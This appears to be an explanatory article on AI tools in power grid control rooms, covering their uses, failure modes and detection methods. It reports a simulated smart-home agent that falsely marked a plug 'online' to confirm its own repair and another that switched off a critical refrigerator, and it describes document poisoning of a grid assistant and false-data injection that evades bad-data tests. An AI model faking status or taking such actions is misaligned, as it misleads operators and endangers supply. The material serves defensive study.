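# When AI tools fail in power grid control: detecting the failure, falling back and operating manually

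## How a grid control room works and where AI is used in it

Grid operators are companies that run high-voltage electricity networks from control rooms staffed day and night. In these rooms, certified staff called system operators monitor measurements from thousands of points, check whether the grid would survive the next equipment failure, and order changes if it would not. They rely heavily on software, some of which now uses machine learning. The machine learning software forecasts demand, checks maintenance plans and, in Switzerland, orders balancing energy from power plants without a person approving each order. AI control tools are programs like these that either advise system operators or act on the grid. When one of these tools fails, the problem the system operator faces depends on what the tool was doing and which older controls are still running.

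### Balance and limits

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power plants have to produce at every moment what customers are using, plus losses. The only immediate buffer is the spinning mass of turbines and generators. If a plant drops out, customers go on drawing the same power, the difference comes out of the rotation of the remaining machines, and they slow down. Grid frequency (nominally 50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) falls with them. In the first moments the rate of fall is roughly

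df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP the missing power and E the energy in the rotating machines. Take a 50-hertz grid whose machines hold 100,000 megawatt-seconds. If it loses a 1,000-megawatt plant, frequency starts dropping by 0.25 hertz per second. At about 49 hertz European grids begin disconnecting customers automatically to save the rest, and with no response from other plants that point is four seconds away.

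Losses on that scale are rare, but smaller imbalances are constant. The usual causes are wrong weather or consumption forecasts, short-notice changes at power plants, and unusual flows between countries, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an account from the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid.

Lines also have limits, because current heats the conductor, which expands and makes the line sag towards whatever is below it. On long lines, voltage or stability problems can set a lower limit than heat does. System operators cannot simply choose how much power each line carries, because power divides over all available paths according to their electrical properties. When one line trips, its load moves to neighbouring lines in a fraction of a second. The N-1 rule therefore requires that, with N elements in service, the loss of any single one must leave all the others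 within their limits.

A grid is congested if it is already overloaded or would break this rule. The system operator can pay one plant to produce less and another to produce more, which is expensive. The operator can also change the topology by opening and closing switches in substations so that power takes other routes. This costs almost nothing, but *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes it as a largely unexploited resource because there are so many possible combinations.

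### Who is responsible for what

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for North America, assigns duties to roles. A balancing authority keeps supply, demand and exchange with its neighbours in balance within its area. A transmission operator manages flows, voltages and switching on lines and in substations. A reliability coordinator monitors a wide region containing many balancing authorities and transmission operators, and can order any of them to act. One organisation may hold several roles. For example, the California Independent System Operator (California ISO) is the balancing authority for most of its state and the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States.

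European law makes one kind of company, the transmission system operator, responsible for both balancing and transmission. "Operator" in this term means the company, not the person at the control desk. The Dutch transmission system operator is TenneT and the Swiss one is Swissgrid. Regional coordination centres make cross-border calculations and recommendations, mostly for the day ahead. They are the closest equivalent to the American reliability coordinator, but only the national companies can give orders in real time.

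### One cycle of work

The cycle starts with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Every few seconds, it collects switch positions, power flows and voltages from the substations. It raises an alarm when a value leaves its range or a breaker opens, and it also carries commands from the control room to the substations.

Raw measurements contain errors and gaps and contradict one another. The energy management system (EMS), the set of programs that runs on SCADA data, therefore includes a state estimator. Every minute or every few minutes this program searches for the set of voltages x across the whole grid that best fits all measurements together, usually by minimising

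Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is a measured value, hᵢ(x) is the value that instrument should show if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error, which is used to give less accurate instruments less weight. Because there are more measurements than unknowns, the program can estimate a missing value or detect a bad one.

Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state. It simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time, often for thousands of cases, recomputes the flows and lists every case that would break a limit. Without a valid state estimate, its results are unreliable.

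If the list shows that losing line A would load line B to 108% of its rating, the system operator looks for a remedy, tests it in a study copy of the grid model, and then switches equipment remotely or telephones a power plant or a neighbouring control room. The next round of measurements shows whether the remedy worked. Planners run much the same calculation on forecasts. Viebahn and colleagues explain that at TenneT, the check of each day's grid begins the evening before.

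### What runs without anyone's help

Protective relays are one of three conventional controls that work faster than any of this. They measure current and voltage locally and open a breaker within about a tenth of a second of a short circuit. But they protect equipment, not the supply as a whole. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, that line's load shifts onto others.

Governors at power plants respond to the speed of their turbines. With a typical setting (a "droop" of 5%), a governor raises its plant's output by 4% of capacity when the frequency of a 50-hertz grid falls by 0.1 hertz. It does this within seconds, without a signal from the control room. Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency below its target.

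Automatic generation control (AGC), a central program, brings the frequency back to its target. Every few seconds it computes the area control error (ACE), which measures in megawatts how far an area is from meeting its balancing obligation, and sends power plants new set-points to reduce it. AGC depends on SCADA data and the control centre's computers, so a failure in either can stop AGC while governors and relays keep working.

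None of these three needs machine learning, and the AI tools described below do not replace them. These tools work over minutes, hours or days, so losing one seldom threatens the grid within seconds, provided the reserves and margins were adequate when it failed.

### AI tools in daily use

Forecasting is the oldest application. Utilities were already using neural networks to forecast demand in the 1990s, and machine learning is now commonly used in wind and solar forecasts too. Newer tools forecast things that hardly existed then. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes two that are in use. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both produce forecasts for the next two hours in five-minute steps, and also for a day and a week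 ahead. Each averages the results of seven machine-learning models and uses a separate neural network for some kinds of extreme weather.

Swissgrid has gone furthest in using AI for balancing. European grid operators buy two main kinds of reserve for restoring frequency. The automatic kind follows a central controller, much like AGC. The manual kind is cheaper but runs only when somebody orders it, so the challenge is to order enough of it early enough. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* predicts the coming imbalance with machine learning, calculates the cheapest mix of reserves and places the orders itself.

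When the tool was introduced in May 2024, it only gave advice. Steiner reports that system operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time; Swissgrid even brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. In May 2025 the company let the tool act directly. By November, according to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), it was carrying out 96% of balancing activations. The imbalance forecast was off by an average of 51 megawatts, compared with 81 for the system operators, and the company projected annual costs of 198 million euros instead of 256 million.

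Those are the company's own figures, and the savings are a projection. Swissgrid (2026) also reported that activations of automatic reserve fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and credited the autopilot with part of the drop. The autopilot was running for only about half of that period, and solar forecasts improved at the same time, so its share is hard to judge. Swissgrid still calls it a pilot application in places, but it performs 96% of its task in live operation, so in practice it is in service.

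California ISO's tool is used earlier in the cycle, to check requests to take lines or generators out of service for maintenance, and people make the final decision. Each outage changes the assumptions used in contingency analysis, and an error in a request can lead to a problem in real time. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) described a 2025 pilot in which a large language model checks the requests for anomalies, answers questions about procedures with references, and suggests next steps. The California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called it a pilot. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that the system is now in production and processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. Khuhro is an executive of the company that sells the system, though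 the results came from a California ISO presentation at an engineering conference.

TenneT's GridOptions is the best-known example of congestion advice, though it is a borderline case of AI. It proposes substation switching plans for the next day, at first for a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Viebahn and colleagues found that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) counts it among the first AI-based decision tools in any control room, while noting that the field is "still in its infancy". But the first version was strictly conventional optimisation, with no machine learning. It computed the flows for every permitted topology, filtered the results, and found good sequences with a shortest-path algorithm. Its developers listed machine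 learning as a possible way to speed it up later. GridOptions is still good evidence of how system operators work with software that recommends actions.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) found that tools for optimising topology were partly developed and operational at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage.

### Prototypes and research

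Alarm handling is an obvious use for AI, because a large disturbance can flood the system operator with messages, but the tools for it are less mature. In March, EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, presented aLLarMa, a language-model application that anyone can try as a demonstration. Users can ask in plain English which alarms matter or which keep repeating, and a recent update adds basic suggested actions. EPRI labels parts of the application early-stage. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* shows a similar alarm dashboard that a US national laboratory built with federal money. It runs on a local model and is linked to eGridGPT, the laboratory's control-room assistant.

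In contingency screening, machine learning would quickly pick out the dangerous cases so that the full calculation doesn't have to cover every case. ERCOT lists a similar use only as a potential one. Its current program for finding a secure and economical dispatch is so slow that staff have to limit the scope of real-time studies, and machine learning might let them widen it. ERCOT also lists language models that recommend emergency actions as a potential use, but warns that the models' probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

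*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a less mature use, in which language-model agents set up and run grid simulations for European grid operators. It presents this work as a first step. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven output and output that nobody can audit are holding utilities back. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Being able to do so matters after a failure, when somebody has to decide whether the tool may go back into service.

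### Three modes, and what a failure leaves to do

A NERC white paper of November 2024 distinguishes three modes of using AI in real-time operation: active control, co-pilot and decision support. In active control, the software issues the command. A co-pilot proposes an action for a person to accept or reject, while decision support provides information that the person uses to decide what to do. The last two modes overlap in practice. TenneT calls GridOptions decision support although it recommends complete switching plans, and California ISO calls its maintenance checker a co-pilot although much of its output is information.

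When a tool in active control stops, somebody has to take over its task while the grid keeps running. If the Swiss autopilot stopped, the automatic reserve would continue to cover imbalances until it ran out. Meanwhile, the system operator would have to estimate the coming imbalance and order manual reserve by hand. Control rooms did this for decades, but Swissgrid's argument for the tool is that specialists have hardly any time for such analysis on a busy day. With 96% of activations automated, they also now get little practice at it. If the autopilot kept running on a bad forecast, they would have to notice the problem and stop the autopilot before correcting its orders.

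Operators work more slowly when they lose a co-pilot. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) puts manual topology work at about 45 minutes in the German planning process, while Belgian operators aim for under 30. Thirty minutes is tolerable the evening before but may be far too long during an emergency. Khuhro reports that reviewing one day's outage requests in the western region takes analysts roughly 40 hours. An organisation that had reassigned those analysts could not fix the staff shortage overnight.

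TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans, which the developers revised with the system operators about once a month. A new set every day would have overloaded the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan before they can apply it. The fixed list also helps when the software is down, because operators who have worked from it for weeks can keep using it, although they would have to check each plan against the day's forecast with the ordinary grid simulator.

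When a decision-support tool fails, the system operator loses an input but still does the task. Without ERCOT's battery forecast, for instance, they could use current readings and a simpler estimate, and hold more reserve to cover the added uncertainty. A wrong but plausible forecast is harder to notice than a missing one. It goes into the plan for the next few hours, and the operator may discover the error only when the reserve they counted on is not there.

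## The ways an AI control tool can fail

When an AI control tool fails, the system operator rarely knows the cause at first and has only the screen to go by. The failure can appear in five ways. The tool may have stopped sending output. It may have frozen on an old result. Its output may look reasonable but be wrong. If the tool is in active control, it may be sending wrong commands to equipment. Or it may raise so many false alarms that people have learned to ignore it.

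Frozen output and plausible but wrong output are silent failures, because the tool seems to be working. The same cause can produce different symptoms, so a broken data link may blank one tool and freeze another, depending on how the programmers handled missing input. The measurements below concern AI itself, but they come from test grids, historical data and simulations, not from live control rooms.

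### Stopped and frozen tools

A forecasting tool might run on a vendor's cloud servers, receiving measurements from the control centre and returning a forecast every five minutes. If the network or the cloud service goes down, the request times out and the forecast on the screen expires without a replacement. A software update can also stop the forecasts, for instance if the new version needs a data column that the old database doesn't supply. Delay alone may be enough to make a tool fail, because a recommendation for 18:05 is useless at 18:09. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, warn in joint guidance that cloud connections can add delay and that AI systems may miss the strict timing of industrial control.

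An AI tool can freeze in two ways. In the simpler one, the tool stops but its last result stays on the display, and operators can see from the time stamp that it is old. In the other, the tool keeps running on old inputs. Suppose a wind farm's measurements stop at 14:00. Many data systems keep the last good value and flag it as old. If the AI tool ignores the flag, then at 16:00 it treats the 14:00 wind measurement as current and issues a new forecast, correctly stamped 16:00 but based on two-hour-old data.

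### Plausible but wrong output

Bad telemetry can also cause errors without freezing. If a miscalibrated meter reads 5% low and the tool uses that reading uncorrected, everything it computes from the reading will be slightly off. Accurate measurements can lead to wrong output too, if the grid is in a state that was absent from the training data. Training adjusts the numbers in a learned model so that its outputs fit past examples. Far from those examples, the model still returns an output on time and in the usual format, but nothing in the training controls what that output is.

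Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, trained models to replace an optimal power flow program, which finds the cheapest set of power-plant outputs that respects the grid's limits. On a 118-node test grid, the top-ranked model for full alternating-current calculations had an average error in plant output of 0.306% under typical conditions and 87.063% under heavy, congested load. In a milder test, with roughly twice the usual spread in demand, errors typically doubled or tripled.

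The heavy-load test was harsh because it changed the grid's operating limits as well as the loads, and that model's inputs contained only the loads. But operating limits also change on real grids. Only two methods kept violations low, and both passed the model's prediction to a conventional optimisation that used the new limits. For the alternating-current version, this took about 50 times as long as the prediction alone, though still around half a second.

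Switching a line out also takes an AI tool outside its training data, because it changes how the same loads turn into flows and voltages. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) explains why a model fitted to one topology is systematically inaccurate on another, and why giving it the new topology doesn't by itself correct the error. The loss of performance can be moderate, however. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), models tested on single outages absent from their training broke more limits than before, but their extra cost stayed comparable to the 3–4% of a standard simplified calculation.

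Drift gradually makes a demand forecast less accurate. As customers install more rooftop solar panels and batteries each month, the evening demand curve changes shape, and a model trained on older years gets a little worse without any single day standing out. Extreme weather can cause the same problem abruptly. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes that many demand models assume stable conditions and can degrade when an extreme event disrupts those conditions.

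Some tools are less accurate from the first day than their tests indicated. Golkar, de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, predicted storm outages across US counties from weather forecasts and the state of the ground. When they computed the ground data up to the moment of the predicted outage, the inputs included part of the storm itself, which a tool in service could not have measured yet. This inflated the measured skill of those inputs by 42–53% and produced no error message.

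Software changes are harder to reason about, because a tool can react to changes that have no physical meaning. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, described the same grid in different ways, for example by renumbering its nodes or choosing another reference angle, which should not have changed the models' answers. They tested 17 model configurations, of which two were released, trained models and 15 were untrained networks included to test designs. Each configuration failed at least 6 of 13 such tests, and still failed at least 4 when the tolerance was a thousand times looser. They traced the failures in one released model to an indexing bug and three choices in how it prepares data. If a control-room tool had a fault like this, a routine database update could change its recommendations even if no line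 or power plant had changed.

Tampering, like bad telemetry, gives the tool false inputs, but someone chooses the errors deliberately. The tool then computes correctly from them. *SoK* (2026), a review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker corrupts a document that a grid assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to the hurried operator to follow procedure.

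### When a language model invents the answer

Language models can also make up facts. They produce text by choosing likely continuations, so when they lack a fact, they can supply a plausible but false one. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 hard questions about power systems, without calculators, search or other tools. The models answered 39.35% of the questions correctly overall, and the best, GPT-5.4, answered 73.5% correctly. They scored lowest, at 21.75%, on checking whether a grid was within its limits.

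Some questions left out information needed to answer them. One gave the voltage magnitudes at the two ends of a lossless line and asked which way the active power flows. That depends on the voltage angles, which the question didn't give, so the correct response was that the direction can't be determined. The ten models were right on 41.43% of such questions, compared with 77.89% of those that gave enough information. Several of the models are small and none is among the strongest of late 2026, so their lower accuracy on unanswerable questions is more informative than the exact percentages. When the researchers supplied verified network data, GPT-5.4's score on questions about grid connections rose from 70% to 97.5%.

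A language model with access to a calculation program invents fewer numbers, but it still has to choose what to calculate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on a 39-node grid with 1,035 possible outages of two lines at once. The agents had to find the 20 worst outages and could run an exact check on only 80. GPT-5.5 found an average of 30% of the 20 worst, with wide variation between runs. A simple rule, checking the most heavily loaded lines first, found 52%.

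GPT-5.5 had checked every case it reported, so the cases on its lists were sound, but it left out other dangerous ones. It did usually find the worst case or one nearly as severe. Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for a claim, unsupported by calculations, that an unsafe case is secure. A system operator who reads a short list of dangers as complete makes the same error by assuming that the omitted cases are safe. Their test covered only overloaded lines and used a simplified flow model.

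### Wrong actions and false alarms

When a tool is in active control, its wrong output becomes an order that changes the grid before anyone has read it. If the Swiss balancing autopilot computed an imbalance with the wrong sign, it would order more power during a surplus. The next measurements would show a larger surplus, and the autopilot would order still more power unless the fault had cleared or a limit stopped it.

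An agent can also corrupt the data that would reveal its mistake. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) describes 810 runs in which nine language models managed simulated homes before, during and after power cuts. One agent could not get a television plug working again, so it published the status "online" for the plug and then used that status to confirm the repair. Another switched off a refrigerator labelled critical. Others noted what needed doing but did not act on it.

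These were homes, and a transmission control room would give software far narrower permissions. But letting a tool write to the status data it reads is dangerous in both settings, and a result about updates also applies to both. The researchers used an automatic method to improve the agents' instructions, and with six of the nine models the new version saved more battery charge but served less of the critical demand. For Qwen3.8-27B, one of the best models, the share of critical demand met fell from 84% to 62%, a drop that a test of battery charge alone would have missed.

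When dangerous cases are rare, even a tool with a low error rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. For example, if a screening tool examines 10,000 cases a day, catches all 5 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms, and only about one alert in 21 is real. Investigating every alert would take a system operator hours, but if the operator stops investigating, the tool no longer helps, even though it is running as designed. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the extra mental load and distraction from alarm errors among the risks, but give no measured rates.

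### Why a confidence figure can mislead

Many forecasts come with a range, and a 90% range should contain the actual value nine times out of ten. The model estimates the width of the range from its errors on earlier data, so the width reflects the forecast's uncertainty under past conditions. If conditions change in a way that the inputs don't capture, the range stays narrow.

*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a forecast becoming unreliable after conditions change. It covers the power use of a 448-processor computing cluster. Use of the cluster rose in mid-May, and about 61% of the training data came from before the rise. In August and September, one model's 90% range for the next 24 hours contained only 63.4% of the outcomes. A second model, which took the full course of the previous day as input, gave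 ranges twice as wide and covered 87.6%. Correcting the first model with its errors from the latest two weeks raised its coverage to 87.3%, but on the first day after a change there are no errors from the new conditions to use for the correction.

The same fault can go unnoticed in an average. The 90% ranges that Golkar and colleagues computed for outage severity had the right coverage overall but contained only 47.6% of tropical-cyclone events. They attributed this to hurricanes playing a larger part in the test year than in the year used to set the ranges. Separate ranges for each type of hazard corrected most of the shortfall, but only in hindsight, because the records assign the type after the event. Reserves sized from such a range would have been adequate on most days but far too small in a hurricane.

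### One fault that disables tool and backup

A backup helps only if it keeps working when the tool fails. Suppose a tool and its backup are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about one hour a year. If a shared server causes half of each one's downtime, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A shared telecommunications link also makes simultaneous failures more likely, and losing it can stop automatic generation control (AGC) along with the forecast.

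Wrong data shared by a tool and its backup is worse than a failed shared server in one respect, because both keep working and agree with each other. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local distribution network with 26 solar plants, where requests to let some plants feed in more power had to pass a conventional voltage check. All the requests were deliberately set close to the limit. The check approved 3% of the unsafe requests when the records were correct, but 42% when one solar plant was recorded on the wrong one of the three electrical phases. The request and the check both relied on that wrong record. When data from the solar plants was deliberately falsified, the check approved 95% of unsafe requests.

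Xia then added readings from customers' meters and a small trial step before each full change. Under the wrong phase record, unsafe approvals fell to 12%. Some remained partly because the meters carried the same faulty phase labels, so their readings were only partly independent evidence. The stricter check also rejected 22% of safe requests when nothing was wrong.

Three Claude language models that could choose their own checks usually consulted the meters without being told to. When the phase record was wrong, they caused violations in 4, 1 and 0 of 23 unsafe cases, whereas a script that trusted the shared data caused them in 13.

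The common element may lie outside the company. Thapa and colleagues point out that organisations that look independent can depend on the same models, cloud providers and update channels. Two neighbouring grid operators with the same forecasting vendor could receive the same faulty update on the same night, and each might be relying on the other for emergency power.

### An evening when the forecast is 1,500 megawatts too low

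This example is invented. A grid operator plans by net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, or the amount other plants have to supply. Net load rises steeply in the evening, when the sun sets and people come home. At noon, an AI tool forecasts a net load of 26,000 megawatts for 19:00. But its weather input has not updated since early morning. The evening will be hotter than that input shows, and air conditioners will push net load to 27,500 megawatts.

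The planners add 2,000 megawatts of reserve to the forecast and schedule 28,000 megawatts of generation. They leave off several steam plants that total 1,500 megawatts and take six hours to start. Those plants would have to start by 13:00 to be available at 19:00.

| Megawatts | 17:00 | 18:00 | 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast net load | 20,000 | 23,000 | 26,000 |
| Actual net load | 20,100 | 23,700 | 27,500 |
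| Plant capacity running | 22,000 | 25,000 | 28,000 |
| Reserve left | 1,900 | 1,300 | 500 |

The remaining reserve equals the planned reserve minus the forecast error. At first, frequency stays normal because AGC and the regular dispatch raise the output of running plants to follow actual demand, but this uses up the spare capacity. The largest plant on this grid produces 1,200 megawatts, and a few minutes after 18:00 the reserve is too small to cover its loss.

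If the system operator notices at 18:10, they can start 600 megawatts of fast gas turbines, which take 20 minutes to start, buy 300 megawatts from a neighbouring grid, and call on large customers who have agreed to cut their use by 300. That restores the reserve to 1,700 megawatts by 19:00. If the operator doesn't notice until 18:55, the turbines can't start in time, and the neighbouring grid may have no power to sell because of the same heat. If the largest plant then trips with 500 megawatts in reserve, the grid is 700 megawatts short. The customers under contract can cover 300 of that if they respond at once, and the operator has to disconnect other customers to cover the remaining 400.

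Now suppose the forecast stops arriving at noon. The planners notice and use the last similar hot day instead, which gives them 26,500 megawatts for 19:00. They know this estimate is rough, so they add 1,000 megawatts to the usual reserve and start the steam plants before 13:00. The estimate turns out to be 1,000 megawatts too low, but with 29,500 running, they still have 2,000 to spare at 19:00. The extra plants cost money and would be unnecessary on most evenings. If the forecast had stopped at 17:00, it would have been too late to start the steam plants, and the outcome would have depended on whether the noon forecast was right.

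## How a malfunction is detected

The simplest check on an AI control tool shows only whether it is running. The tool adds one to a counter every few seconds, a signal engineers call a heartbeat, and a separate program raises an alarm if the counter stops. With a beat every 10 seconds and an alarm after three missed beats, the system operator learns of a crash in about half a minute. The separate program has to run on other hardware, or a server failure will stop both without an alarm.

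A tool can keep sending a regular heartbeat signal while it works from old data, so the age of each input also needs to be checked. The output's time stamp is not enough, because it will be fresh even when the inputs are old. Checking input ages still misses a faulty device that puts new time stamps on a stuck value. An alarm on values that never change catches most of these cases, because a real wind farm's output varies from minute to minute, but it needs an exception for solar plants at night.

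Range checks reject inputs that can't be true. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* (Cooper, Bretas and Meyn, 2023) describes a filter that removes physically impossible readings, such as a negative voltage magnitude, before state estimation begins. A limit on how fast a value may change works similarly. But a real disturbance also produces extreme readings, and if the permitted range is too narrow, the filter will discard them just when the operator needs them.

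### The state estimator's test for bad measurements

A meter that reads 5% low passes every range check, but the state estimator can often detect the error by comparing the reading with others. This test is decades older than today's AI control tools, and it clearly shows the uses and limits of cross-checking.

The test reuses the sum that the estimator minimises. At the best-fitting state x̂, each reading still differs from its expected value by a residual, zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂), and the sum is

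J = Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂)) / σᵢ)²

If the instruments' errors are independent and normally distributed, J follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends only on the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The distribution gives a threshold that J would exceed in only, say, 5% of runs with healthy instruments. If J is above the threshold, some of the data is probably bad.

To find the faulty measurement, the program divides each residual by its expected spread, which is smaller than the instrument's typical error σᵢ because the estimate is partly fitted to that same reading. If the largest normalised residual exceeds a limit, the program removes that measurement and estimates the state again. JuliaGrid's *Bad Data Analysis*, the manual of a grid-analysis package, uses a limit of 4.

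Suppose three meters measure the flow on one short line. Each has a typical error of 5 megawatts, and they read 400, 404 and 430. The best estimate is their average, 411.3, which leaves residuals of −11.3, −7.3 and 18.7. J is then 21.2, above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for three measurements and one unknown. The expected spread of each residual is 5 × √(2/3), or 4.08 megawatts. The third meter therefore has a normalised residual of 4.6, and the program removes its reading. The new estimate is 402, and J falls to 0.32, below its new threshold of 3.84.

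With only two meters, reading 400 and 430, J would be 18 and the program would still detect a problem. But both meters would have the same normalised residual, so the program couldn't identify which one was wrong.

On a large grid, the sum J can stay below its threshold despite a bad reading. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, the documentation of a product for utilities, gives an example with 500 more measurements than unknowns and a threshold of about 553. If J would otherwise be 480, a meter that is wrong by seven times its typical error adds roughly 49, and the total of 529 passes. The meter's own normalised residual would be close to 7, but by default the program skips the individual test when the sum passes, though a setting makes that test run every time. With a 5% threshold, an estimator that runs every minute would also raise 72 false alarms a day on healthy data.

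Coordinated false data can pass both tests. Suppose the three meters correctly read 400, 404 and 402, and an attacker adds 30 to each. The estimate moves from 402 to 432, the residuals stay exactly the same, and J is still 0.32. On a whole grid the attacker has to shift every affected reading by the amount it would change if the grid really were in the false state. In the linear approximation, where H describes how the measurements respond to the state and c is the error the attacker wants in the estimate, the false data is Hc, and

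(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residuals on the two sides are identical. Cooper and colleagues point out that the attacker's success depends on how many meters the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows about the grid's layout. They add that a version of the problem can arise without an attack. If the model shows a line in service that is actually out, several residuals can be wrong in ways that partly mask one another.

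An AI tool benefits from this test only if it reads the estimator's results. A tool that takes raw measurements from SCADA still receives readings that the estimator has rejected.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Range checks also miss combinations of ordinary values that were absent from the training data. A demand of 27,000 megawatts may be normal in August and a temperature of 5 degrees normal in January, but the tool may never have trained on the two together. The usual remedy is to score how much each input differs from the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines an input x as unfamiliar if its score s(x) reaches a threshold λ. The score can be the distance from x to the most similar training examples, or how much several separately trained models disagree about x.

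Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested two scores for detecting unfamiliar conditions on a learned controller for a simulated low-voltage network with 907 nodes. One score measures disagreement among models, and the other is a simple distance to similar examples. The unfamiliar conditions included load surges, falsified measurements and consumption data from London households. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar cases, the disagreement score wrongly flagged 5.8% of the familiar ones and the distance score flagged 5.95%.

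The two scores differed more in how well they identified the cases that did harm. Performance tended to fall more when disagreement was larger (a rank correlation of 0.61), while for the simpler scores the correlation was slightly negative. A distance score can therefore warn the system operator that conditions are unusual, but it is a poor guide to whether the tool will handle them badly.

A tool moved to another company's grid would constantly receive unfamiliar inputs. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, trained models on small grids and tested them on a 500-node grid that was not in the training data. Varying the line data during training improved the results by up to 54.6%, but models trained on several small grids still performed worse than a model trained on the target grid.

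The test misses wrong inputs that resemble the training data, such as a weather file from the day before. In the hypothetical evening described earlier, where a stale weather input made the forecast 1,500 megawatts too low, an unfamiliarity score would probably have stayed low all day.

### A second method

Comparing the tool's output with a simpler estimate can catch errors of this kind, even if the estimate is less accurate than the tool. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for Texas Reliability Entity, which oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, describes a basic model that predicts the state's hourly demand with an average error of 480 megawatts, on a system with peaks of 70,000 to 85,000 megawatts. The model uses no weather data or list of holidays, so it takes few resources to run and wouldn't be affected by an outdated weather file.

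The same omissions make it least accurate on hot days and holidays, when the two methods will often disagree although nothing is broken. A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, and somebody still has to find out which. The methods can also roughly agree when both are wrong. In the invented evening, the estimate based on the last similar hot day was 26,500 megawatts, and the tool's was 26,000. A gap of 500 would hardly alarm anyone, although the true figure was 27,500. Comparing the inputs would have worked better, because thermometers at noon would already have shown higher temperatures than the weather file.

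The comparison is most useful when the two methods share no data. In Xia's simulations, a conventional check approved a large share of unsafe actions when it relied on the same wrong record as the request.

### Trying an action in a conventional calculation

A control room can check a recommended action more rigorously than a forecast, because it can first try the action on a copy of the grid model. The agent described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) saves a copy of the network, applies its proposed repair and runs a conventional power-flow calculation. It then looks for voltages outside 95–105% of nominal and lines loaded above 100%. If it finds any, it tries another repair.

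Checking a recommended action requires an unambiguous description of it. The language model in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) therefore writes its switching recommendations as structured lists that a program can verify before anyone carries them out. The calculation must also succeed. *GridMind* (2025), a language-model assistant for grid studies, accepts a result only if the solver found a solution and power balances to within 0.0001 per unit, or 10 kilowatts on the commonly used base of 100 megawatts.

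Where a learned model replaces the power-flow program, checking its answer takes much less computation than solving the problem in full. A computer can put the model's voltages into the physical equations and check whether the current flowing into each node equals the current flowing out. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) applied this kind of test to both learned and conventional programs. It reports the worst violation as well as the average, since a good average can hide a physically impossible result at one node. The learned models it tested failed to scale beyond small grids.

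Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a check that simulates each action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a line. A learned controller ran a simulated 14-node grid for up to 200 steps. It kept the grid running for an average of 187.6 steps with the check and 164.3 without it. After a forced line outage, the unchecked controller failed within about 50 steps on average. The check improved survival there too, but it rejected actions frequently.

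When random actions were applied after passing a safety check, the grid lasted only 102.1 steps in normal conditions. Each action was acceptable when taken, but a check that looks one step ahead can't prevent a series of such actions from endangering the grid. To confirm that the new state meets the N-1 rule, a one-step check also has to repeat the calculation for each possible outage. A power-flow check covers only what the tool submits, so it won't reveal a dangerous outage missing from the tool's list. The language-model agents tested by Mylonas and colleagues made this kind of omission.

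### Comparing predictions with outcomes

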